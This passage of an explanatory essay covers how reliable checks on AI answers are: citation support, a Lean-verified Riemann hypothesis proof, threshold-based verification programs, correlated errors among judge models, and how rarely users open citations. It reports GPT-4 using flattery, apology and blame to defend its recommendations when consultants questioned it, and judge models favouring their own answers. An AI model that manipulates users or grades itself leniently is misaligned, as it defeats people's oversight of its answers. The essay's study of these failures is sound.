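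Value judgements have a similar problem. Two people who accepted Oumi's finding that about 90% of the answers in Google's overviews were right reacted to it very differently. Pratik Verma, who runs a company that helps people understand AI systems, considered the overviews about as accurate as any leading AI system. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, called the errors "misinformation operating at industrial scale". Verma's comparison can be checked, but whether one wrong answer in ten is acceptable depends on what people use the answers for and how much harm they will tolerate.

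A conclusion reasoned from genuine sources can still be wrong. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 research calculations in theoretical physics in *TheoPhysEval*. As far as they knew, nobody had published the answers. One problem concerned black strings (stretched-out relatives of black holes) in a four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper solves the five-dimensional version. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the paper and used its formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. A checker that compared their formulas with the paper would have passed them.

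Sources can even introduce errors. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting values from a relevant paper instead of the ones specified in the question. It didn't make this mistake without web access. Overall, access made little difference. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with access and 46 without, Opus solved 46 either way, and GLM solved 21 with access and 26 without. Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once, so differences of this size may be due to chance. The papers contained methods but no answers, so checking an answer required redoing the calculation.

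### A result that no source could confirm

The Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. Anyone who looked up "The Riemann hypothesis is true" that morning would have found many pages that called it unproved. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong.

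There wasn't even a paper to read. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge instead released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they had confirmed:

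1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it long before the proof existed.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it, some of them by outside programmers working in different programming languages. Two come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

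Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, the basic assumptions it builds on. Rubinstein also published the scripts so others could repeat the work.

A proof checker tests whether each step follows from the rules. It doesn't compare the proof with other people's writing, and its verdict doesn't depend on the author's reputation or on how plausible the result sounds. This makes a pass extremely strong evidence. Suppose the proof had started with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and that the checks passed every valid proof and one in a million invalid ones. A pass would raise the chance to 99.9%. Evidence with Oumi's likelihood ratio of 1.4 would have raised it only to about 1 in 700.

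A program can confirm that code proves a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

A web search on the Riemann hypothesis now finds pages that report the proof, so it gives the right answer again. Those pages are good evidence because the proof has been checked. Few claims outside mathematics and software have been checked in a comparable way.

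### When the reference is wrong

A correct answer can also fail a check because the reference is wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several more of their physics problems. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all of Astra's answers to those problems were marked correct.

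Disagreement between Astra and an expert prompted at least some of these corrections. A mistake they both made would not have caused a disagreement, so some shared errors could remain in the results.

As a model improves, a larger share of its mismatches with the reference answers comes from errors in the reference answers. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong and the model's errors are unrelated to them. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers, assuming that a wrong model answer never matches a wrong reference answer.

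| Share of the model's answers that are right | Answers that don't match the reference | Of these, actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 430 | 30 (7%) |
| 90% | 145 | 45 (31%) |
| 98% | 69 | 49 (71%) |

With the weakest model, mismatched answers are seldom right, but with the strongest model most of them are, so rejecting them all makes the results worse.

Outdated references have the same effect. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of the questions whose answers change over time. A user who compares a chatbot's answer with an old handbook can also reject a correct answer. When an answer and its reference disagree and the stakes are high, it makes sense to check both.

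### Support as a way to object

Support is weak evidence of truth, but Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, gave one reason to want it anyway when he asked The New York Times, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" On this view, a source is worth having because it makes an answer *contestable*. The reader can see what the answer rests on and object if they find a fault, whereas without a source they would have to start from nothing.

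In the decision model's worked example, the check was worth 3.8. If, on the same scale, finding a suitable page takes 6 units of effort and opening one the model has cited takes 1, the reader will check only when there is a citation. The citation is then useful even if answers with citations are no more likely to be right than answers without them, because it brings the effort of checking below the value of the check.

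But the cited page has to be able to show that the answer is wrong. If the model picked pages because they agreed with what it had already written, and the check then passed 60% of wrong answers instead of 30%, the check's value would fall from 3.8 to 1.4. Subtracting 1 for opening the page would leave 0.4.

The link in Google's Yo-Yo Ma answer was enough to show that it was wrong, since anyone who opened the list could find his name. The links in the Bob Marley answer couldn't settle the date, although the two years on the Wikipedia page would have warned a careful reader that there was a problem. Germain's blog post agreed completely with Google's overview, but the citation was still of some use because it showed that the only evidence for Germain's victory came from Germain. Readers had no such clue about the invented Iranian journalists, because the operators had carefully made them look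 independent.

People can contest an argument without being able to read it. In the same week as Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours. Hardly anyone could read Alpöge's 17 million lines, but anyone with enough computing power could run the checks, and a single invalid step would have made the proof fail. An objection could therefore have succeeded, which is what matters most in whether a proof is open to challenge.

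The physics problems also support the argument. When the experts disagreed with Astra, they found specific mistakes by going back over the worked solutions. With only the final answers, they would have had to solve the problems again to tell which answer was right.

How soon someone objects matters too. The earliest article OpenAI identified from the Iranian campaign appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI exposed the campaign in October 2026. For up to 15 months, a reader could have checked a claim against such an article and passed the claim. The exposure helps people who come across the articles now, but it came too late for anyone who had already acted on them.

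## Using several checks, cheap ones first

Suppose an adviser at a support service for charities uses a chatbot to draft replies to a thousand questions a year. Phoning the regulator about every reply would catch nearly all the mistakes but take far too long. Running a checker model on every reply would cost almost nothing but miss some mistakes. The adviser could run the checker on every reply and phone the regulator about only some of them, but would then have to decide which ones.

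### Two thresholds

In the worked example, 10% of answers are wrong, and the check passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Acting on a wrong answer loses 100 and abstaining loses 20. We now add a strong check that is never wrong but loses 4 each time it runs. The table gives the average loss per answer, including the 4 for each strong check but nothing for running cheap ones.

| Policy | Average loss |
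|---|---|
| Act on every answer | 10 |
| Cheap check, then strong check on the passes and abstain on the fails | 7.2 |
| Cheap check, then act on the passes and abstain on the fails | 6.2 |
| Strong check on every answer | 6.0 |
| Cheap check, then act on the passes and strong check on the fails | 5.0 |

The last policy lets 30 errors through, for a loss of 3,000 over the thousand answers. Its 160 strong checks cost 640, and abstaining on the 70 wrong answers they find adds a loss of 1,400. The policy is better than using the strong check on every answer as long as each cheap check costs less than about 1.

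Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out the best policy when the cheap check returns a score w between 0 and 1. They assume that the score is calibrated, so that w is the chance that the answer is right. In the worked example, accepting an answer has an expected loss of 100(1−w), rejecting it loses 20, and the strong check costs 4 plus an expected 20(1−w) for abstaining if the answer turns out to be wrong. Even someone who knew the truth would lose that 20(1−w), so it can be subtracted from all three options:

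accept: 80(1−w)

reject: 20w

strong check: 4

Rejecting is best when w is below 4/20, or 0.2, and accepting is best when w is above 1 − 4/80, or 0.95. Between these thresholds, the strong check is best. The thresholds are the same as for a single answer and a perfect check, but here each answer has its own probability.

Kiyani and colleagues state the result more generally. They assign a penalty of 1 to each strong check, and add penalties of λ₁ times the share of wrong answers accepted without a strong check and λ₂ times the share of right answers rejected without one. If α₀ is the share of all answers that are wrong and α₁ the share that are right, the lower threshold is α₁/λ₂ and the upper one is 1 − α₀/λ₁. The worked example corresponds to λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 4.5.

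### Calibrated and sharp scores

With the best policy, the average penalty is

V = E[min{1, (λ₁/α₀)(1−W), (λ₂/α₁)W}]

where W is the score of a randomly chosen answer and E means the average over answers. The 1 is the cost of a strong check. The next term is the expected penalty for accepting: the answer is wrong with probability 1−W, and λ₁ is divided by α₀ because it applies to a share of the wrong answers, so each wrong answer counts for more when there are few of them. The last term is the same calculation for rejecting a right answer. The policy chooses the smallest of the three for each answer.

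The formula shows why calibration isn't enough. In the worked example, a score of 0.9 for every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but the adviser couldn't use it to decide which replies to phone about. The best policy would be to use the strong check on all of them, for an average loss of 6. Suppose instead that 85% of answers score 0.99 and the rest score 0.39. These scores are also calibrated, and their average is still 0.9. The adviser can now accept the high-scoring answers and phone about the others, which cuts the average loss to 3.3 and the number of calls to 150. Kiyani and colleagues call this property *sharpness*, meaning how often scores are close to 0 or 1.

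A sharp but uncalibrated score can lead the policy to accept answers it should check. If only 90% of the answers that score 0.97 are right, the policy accepts them at an expected penalty of 8 each, when a strong check would have cost 4. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor sharpness, because the adviser can label some answers and rescale the scores, but rescaling can't separate right and wrong answers that have the same score.

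### Testing answers that would have passed

Scores can also become less calibrated as the questions change. Kiyani and colleagues therefore built a program, Selective Strong Verification (SSV), that doesn't assume calibration. The user sets limits on the share of wrong answers the program accepts without a strong check and on the share of right answers it rejects without one. The program adjusts its two thresholds after each strong check.

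The upper threshold moves only when a strong check finds a wrong answer. With a limit of 5%, it rises by 0.95 of a step if that answer scored above the threshold and falls by 0.05 of a step if it scored below. One rise therefore offsets 19 falls, so the threshold settles where about 5% of wrong answers score above it.

This works only if the program sometimes tests answers that it would have accepted. Otherwise, it would find wrong answers only below the threshold, and each one would lower the threshold further, so the program would accept more and more errors without detecting them. SSV therefore sends a small random share of the high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the strong check. If it tests one in ten, each of those results counts ten times as much. Similarly, an adviser who phones the regulator only about doubtful replies will miss errors in replies that look fine, and could catch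 some by phoning about a few of those too.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, whatever the questions, both error rates stay below their limits plus a margin that shrinks over time. If the program tests one in ten of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject, with a step size of 0.05, the margin at 95% confidence is about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and 10 points after 10,000. If 10% of answers are wrong, it takes 100,000 answers to reach 10,000 wrong ones. In practice the error rates came much closer to the limits than the margin guarantees. On mathematics problems with both limits at 5%, the final rates were between 4.3% and 5.3%.

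The limits also apply to averages over all answers. If a tenth of the chatbot's wrong answers use the wrong country's rules, SSV could accept all of them and still meet a limit of 10%.

### Results on mathematics and puzzles

Kiyani and colleagues tested SSV on competition-style mathematics problems and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions and DeepSeek-Chat scored them, one move at a time for Sudoku.

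| Policy | Sudoku puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap scores only | 33.6% | 0 |
| SSV, limits of 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| SSV, limits of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| SSV, limits of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| SSV, limits of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With limits of 1%, SSV solved almost as many puzzles as the policy of checking every move, with 46% fewer strong checks.

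In mathematics, SSV could skip more strong checks when the scores separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. On easy problems, right answers scored 0.90 on average and wrong ones 0.33, and SSV came close to the highest possible accuracy with few strong checks. On the hardest problems, the averages were 0.64 and 0.26, and SSV reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while checking everything reached 63.5% with 2.8.

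### Learning which cheap check to use

An adviser may have several cheap checks to choose from, and the best one may differ between simple and difficult questions. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, extend SSV to this case. Their program, OMVV, picks one checker for each answer and gives each checker its own two thresholds. It judges a checker by the loss

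λ(s − g)² + (1−λ)c

where s is the score based on that checker, g is 1 if the strong check finds the answer right and 0 if not, and c is the cost of running the checker. The weight λ sets how much accuracy matters compared with cost. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the answer is wrong. A checker that costs 0.1 and scores it 0.7 has a loss of 0.295, while one that costs 0.2 and scores it 0.3 has a loss of 0.145. The dearer checker did better here, so OMVV would become more likely to choose it.

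OMVV has the same kind of guarantee on errors as SSV, and another on its choice of checker. On average, its total loss exceeds that of the best single checker by an amount that grows no faster than the square root of the number of answers, so the excess per answer shrinks towards zero. However, this loss excludes the cost of the strong checks, which is often the largest part of the total cost, and OMVV is guaranteed only to nearly match the best single checker, not to beat it.

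One of the four tests used 400 factual questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. GPT-4o-mini wrote five possible answers to each, and two small Qwen models were the cheap checkers. One cost 10% as much to run as a strong check, and the other cost 20% as much. Both error limits were 20%.

| Method | Questions answered correctly | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Average cost per check |
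|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSV with the cheaper checker | 80.3% | 40.3% | 4.1% | 0.293 |
| SSV with the dearer checker | 80.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 0.345 |
| OMVV with both | 83.3% | 19.9% | 19.9% | 0.278 |

OMVV was the cheapest method and the only one to meet both limits. It was also the most accurate, but by only 11 questions. The results in both SSV rows were well over the limit for accepting wrong answers, which shows that the guarantee on errors offers little assurance over a short run.

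It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from choosing between checkers. OMVV also counts how many of the other possible answers agree with the one it is judging, and it learns to combine this with the checker's score. Hajihashemi and Shen attribute the improvement to the combined effect. In mathematics, the two checkers gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83, so much of the improvement there may have come from agreement between the answers. OMVV used the cheaper checker less often on hard mathematics problems (19% of the time, down from 55% on easy ones), but it worked on the hard problems after the easy ones, so part of that change may be due to learning over time.

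### From a small model to a large one to a person

A *cascade* can replace a doubtful answer with one from a better and more expensive source, whereas SSV and OMVV can only accept or reject it. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a small model, a large model and a person. The small model answers first, and a model then judges whether the answer is correct. The system uses 100 labelled questions to turn the judging model's probability of "yes" into a calibrated confidence score. If the score is high enough, the system gives the answer. Otherwise, the large model answers the question. At either stage, the system passes the question to a person if the uncertainty is too high.

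The system tries to minimise the sum of the chance of a wrong answer, λ_c times the amount of computation used, and λ_a times the chance of calling on a person. In the experiments, λ_a was 0.1, so calling on a person counted as much as a 10% chance of error.

The large model can judge the small model's answer for much less than it costs to write its own, because processing text costs less than generating it. With Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the accuracy gained per unit of extra cost was 118% higher with this check than with switching straight to the large model on an easy set of school science questions, and 38% higher on a hard set. On two sets of medical questions, the changes were +6% and −4%, with standard errors of 9 to 10 points, so there was no detectable gain. Having the small model judge its own answers produced no clear gain on any of the four sets.

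Fanconi and van der Schaar also let the system adjust its thresholds as it ran. Over 1,000 questions, it did better than either model alone on three of the four sets, with less clear results on one of the medical sets. But it gets feedback only on questions it passes to a person, so it has no feedback on whether the answers it gave were right. SSV's random tests would provide this.

Another problem is that the system decides whether to call on a person based on how imprecise its confidence score is, not how low it is. It could therefore give the large model's answer even if that answer had a well-established 50% chance of being wrong, although under the system's own weights a person is the better choice whenever the chance of error is above 10%.

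### When the strong check can be wrong

The argument for two thresholds also applies to factual claims, because it depends only on probabilities and costs. The measured savings may not carry over, because the strong checks in mathematics and Sudoku used known answers, which the adviser doesn't have. A program compared each Sudoku move with the solution, and GPT-4o compared each mathematical answer with an answer key. GPT-4o was also the strong check for the trivia questions, and its verdicts on facts can be wrong.

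The cheap checks for the trivia questions also differed from the checker models that compare a claim with a text, because they worked without sources. Their instructions were to rate whether the reasoning showed real knowledge and whether the answer was specific and to the point. A fluent wrong answer can easily score well on both.

A strong check can be useful even if it makes mistakes. Suppose the strong check passes 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones among the 160 that fail the cheap check in the worked example. The average loss rises from 5.0 to 5.7, which is still lower than the 6.2 from the cheap check alone.

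A more serious problem occurs when the strong check misses the same errors as the cheap one. SSV's limits count an answer as wrong only if the strong check would reject it. Suppose 100 answers are wrong, and the cheap check rejects 70 and accepts 30. The strong check would reject all of the 70 but only 12 of the 30. SSV would then count 82 wrong answers, of which the cheap check accepts 12, or 15%. The true figure is 30%. A program with a limit of 20% would therefore have room to make the cheap check less strict, even though the true rate is already over the limit. If the adviser's strong check is to read the cited page more carefully, and the page is the English regulator's, no number of tests will reveal the mistake about Scotland.

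### Two checks with the same blind spot

Adding a second cheap check raises the same issue. Suppose it has the same pass rates as the first, and the adviser accepts only answers that pass both. If the two checks make errors independently, 9 of the 100 wrong answers and 729 of the 900 right ones pass both, so 1.2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the second check passes 60% of the wrong answers that passed the first, the figure is 2.4%. If it always gives the same result as the first, the figure stays at 3.6%.

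The next table shows the average loss when the adviser makes the best use of both verdicts, not counting the cost of the checks. The two checks make independent errors on right answers, except where the second check repeats the first.

| Second check | Wrong answers among those that pass both | Loss if an error costs 100 | Loss if an error costs 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently | 1.2% | 6.1 | 8.8 |
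| Passes 60% of the wrong answers the first passed | 2.4% | 5.5 | 12.3 |
| Repeats the first | 3.6% | 6.2 | 15.2 |

When the penalty for an error is 100, an independent second check is worth only 0.1. Answers that fail just one of the two checks are wrong 21% of the time, so abstaining on them is barely better than acting on them. A second check that shares some of the first one's errors is worth more here, 0.7, because more of the wrong answers fail both checks (58 instead of 49). Answers that fail just one check are then wrong only 13% of the time, so the adviser can act on them.

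When an error costs 400, the errors that pass both checks matter much more. A second check is then worth 6.4 if it is independent of the first, but less than half that if it shares some of the first check's errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checks accept the same false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept a share

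p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the share of wrong answers that would pass both checks if the checks were independent, and the second is what shared errors add to it. In the example, p₁ and p₂ are both 0.3, so the terms are 0.09 and 0.21ρ. The middle row of the table, where 18% of wrong answers pass both checks, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43.

### How often models share their mistakes

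Different models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. On another collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. The 60% here isn't comparable with the 60% in the worked example, which is the chance that the second check fails at all when the first has failed.

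Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are, adjusting for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. If the actual figure is 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. Among 130 models, those with higher accuracy made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Two strong models are not necessarily wrong together more often than two weak ones, though, because they make fewer errors overall.

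In the same study, nine judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the analysis accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

The effect is strongest when a model checks its own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept 50 to 79% of its own.

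Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 textual entailment items, the kind of task that checker models do. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The reference answers came from votes of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

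Checking several answers to the same question has a similar weakness. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that a checker's errors on eight answers to the same problem were correlated, carrying only as much information as 1.7 independent errors.

One recent result looks more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether AI agents' work met set requirements. The overlap between their errors averaged 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks, and the models differed in how strict they were. But a low overlap doesn't prove that errors are independent. If two independent checkers are each wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong on 4% of items and at least one is wrong on 36%, an overlap of 11%. Whether 16% or 21% is low therefore depends on how often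 the models were wrong.

### Making checks more independent

Using a model from another family is the easiest change, but the benefit seems small. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on true and false claims from five datasets. On average, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims, compared with the 9.3% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.25. At that correlation, 1.9% of the answers that pass both checks in the worked example would be wrong.

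They also trained simple classifiers to judge claims from the models' internal states. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why a lower correlation helps so little. In the worked example, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of wrong answers among those that pass both checks from 2.2% to 1.9%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second check that passes 20% of wrong answers instead of 30% lowers the share to 1.7%. A more accurate second checker may well help the adviser more than one from a different company.

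Changing the method can also help. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated descriptions of programming tasks into precise formal statements. Changing only the language, so that two translations used different formal languages instead of the same one, modestly reduced how often two wrong translations were wrong in the same way. The rate fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another.

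Another method is to ask about a claim and its opposite. If two checkers both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share an error, which we can detect without knowing which claim is true. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset. The method misses errors where the checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. For example, if both of the adviser's checkers have learned the English rule, they will accept "ten months" and reject "nine months".

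Using different sources for the checks probably matters most for the adviser. If two checkers read the same page, any problem with that page affects both, however different the models are. In the treasurer's case, a second model reading the Charity Commission's page would probably pass the ten-month deadline again, but the same model reading OSCR's page would have a good chance of catching the mistake. A short program, much simpler than a model, could also catch it by comparing the country in the charity's address with the "Applies to England and Wales" label on the cited page and flagging the answer if they didn't match. The program would miss most other errors, but it wouldn't pass a page just because the number matches, as the checker model tends to do.

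## How people use citations and verdicts

A citation works as a check only if someone opens it, and hardly anyone on the web does. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) followed the browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to install a tracking app. Together they made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and 18% of these produced an AI summary.

| What the user did next | Page with a summary | Page without one |
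|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | n/a |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% figure is a little uncertain. The researchers collected only the first three sources in each summary. They also re-ran the searches in April, so some people may have seen a different summary or none. A treasurer who read the summary and then typed in OSCR's address would count as leaving for another site. But even if every click on an ordinary result was an attempt to check the summary, the share would rise only to about 9%.

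Pages with summaries might get fewer clicks only because they answer easier questions. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) adjusted the same data for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits. The odds of clicking a result were still roughly half as high when there was a summary, though the gap was smaller for longer searches. Differences between people were much larger. Someone one standard deviation above average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking. Layout may also matter, since on a phone Google may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".

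### What happens when the summary disappears

An experiment gives better evidence that the summaries themselves reduce clicking. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited US Chrome users to install an extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed Google's summaries and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

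On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, while people for whom it was hidden made 0.61. People made no outside click on 72% of these searches with the summary and 54% without it. The two groups behaved almost alike on searches that triggered no summary, as expected if the summary caused the difference. Agarwal (2026) later reported slightly larger effects, with outside clicks down 39.8% and searches with no outside click up 34.5%.

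The whole effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Summaries lower down made no difference (0.68 clicks against 0.69). However, Google chooses the position, so the searches with lower summaries may have been of a different kind.

Not all of these lost clicks would have been checks, because people with the summary hidden had no AI answer to check and were mostly opening pages to find the answer. But a reader who opens a page for an answer can also see the page's date and scope. For example, a treasurer who goes to the Charity Commission's page for the deadline may notice "Applies to England and Wales". If the treasurer has already read "ten months" in a summary, opening the page takes a separate decision.

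Removing the summaries didn't change how satisfied people were with their searches or how easy they found it to get information. Agarwal and Sen take this as a sign that the summaries bring users little benefit. The finding is also weak evidence about accuracy, because someone who reads a wrong answer and never checks it has no reason to be dissatisfied.

People may also be reassured by the name of a cited site without opening it. Government sites made up 6% of the sources in the summaries Pew Research Center examined, compared with 2% in ordinary results, so the names will often look official. But when Xu and colleagues compared Google's summaries with their sources, they found that the quality of the sources was largely independent of how well they supported the claims. Looking only at the name therefore won't help readers much in finding the one claim in nine that the cited pages didn't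 support.

### Asking the model to defend its answer

Users can also check an answer by questioning the model in the same conversation. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by researchers from Harvard, MIT and Warwick, examines what happens when they do. Walsh describes the study in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

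When the consultants asked for justification, GPT-4 added statistics and other material to support its first recommendation. When they pressed further, it apologised, praised them and stressed how careful it had been, but kept the recommendation. As the questioning continued, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. In one reply, it blamed the consultant for not providing financial data.

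Walsh reports 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026) refers to 244 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. Both could be right if 244 took part and 72 of them tried to validate the output, which would fit Walsh's wording.

Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, fairly objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, defending a recommendation isn't obviously a fault. A consultant asked to justify a choice of brand would probably give more arguments for it too. The classification covers only what the model wrote, so it can't show by itself how many consultants gave in, or how many of those had been right to object.

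Whether or not the tactics are manipulative, a model's defence of its answer is evidence only if the model defends right answers more often than wrong ones. If it defends both equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the user learns nothing from the defence, however good the arguments sound. A model that gives way whenever someone objects is just as uninformative. Walsh advises checking facts outside the chat, which for the treasurer means checking OSCR's page.

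### A worker who chooses how hard to check

Suppose now that an employee uses AI for work and the employer can see only how the work turns out. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* treats this as two choices. The worker picks d, the probability of giving the task to the AI, and s, the effort spent checking what comes back, both between 0 and 1. If h is the chance that the worker gets the task right by hand, a is the chance that the AI does, and φ(s) is the share of the AI's errors that the worker catches, the chance of success is

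(1−d)h + da + d(1−a)φ(s)h

The last term covers errors that the worker catches and then corrects by redoing the task. If C is the cost of doing the task by hand, K(s) is the cost of checking, and the AI itself is free, the worker's total cost is

(1−d)C + d[K(s) + (1−a)φ(s)C]

Each extra bit of checking catches fewer errors than the last. The worker gains from success, loses from failure and bears the full burden of checking. The employer has more to gain and lose, but is affected by only part of that burden.

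The table uses the paper's default values for a worker whose manual work costs 2. The worker gains 14 more from success than from failure, and the employer, who bears 30% of the worker's costs, gains 26 more. The skilled checker chooses the effort that suits them best and catches 59% of the AI's errors, while the unskilled checker catches only 17% even at full effort.

| What the worker does | Chance of success | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
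|---|---|---|---|
| The task by hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks, unskilled | 69% | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Delegates and checks, skilled | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

A worker who is skilled at checking delegates the task to the AI and checks its output, and everyone gains. An unskilled checker delegates without checking, because checking at full effort would lower their own payoff from 3.1 to 2.6. The employer would rather have that worker do the task by hand. The worker isn't lazy and knows the AI is right 65% of the time, but still does best by passing on its output unchecked.

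The paper's main result is that the best choice is always manual work, delegation without checking, or delegation with checking, and that a small difference in skill can move a worker abruptly from one to another. This happens because the payoff is linear in d, so it is best to delegate always or never. If each further increase in delegation carries a larger penalty, the change is smoother.

A more accurate AI can also leave the employer worse off. The unskilled checker in the example works by hand when the AI is right half the time. Once the AI is right more than about 61% of the time, the checker leaves everything to it, and the employer's payoff falls below 6.9 and stays there until the AI is right about 73% of the time.

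Paying the worker more for success is an expensive remedy here. To get this worker back to manual work, the employer would have to add more than 6 per success, which would cost 4.5 on average and bring in only 2. Training the worker to check well could be worth much more, depending on its cost, because it would raise the employer's payoff from 4.9 to 8.6. The paper also finds that rewarding the checking itself, where the employer can observe it, makes more workers check.

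These are mostly predictions. The paper shows how to calculate the model's quantities from data on clinicians reading chest X-rays, but it describes this as a mapping, not a test. In its example, one clinician working alone matched the experts on 17 of 38 cases. With the AI's output, the clinician matched them on 15 and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched them on 14. By the paper's calculation, this clinician checked at about 90% of full effort but caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The 9% figure depends on a difference of one case, so it could easily be due to chance. A proper test would measure how well workers can catch errors before giving them the AI, and then see whether the poor checkers are the ones who stop checking.

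### A reader with too much to read

In Kuhle's model, readers ignore, verify or trust research papers. When papers become easier to write, more of them compete for the same attention, so readers give up more by checking any one of them. Readers then ignore some authors whose papers they would previously have checked, and trust others without checking.

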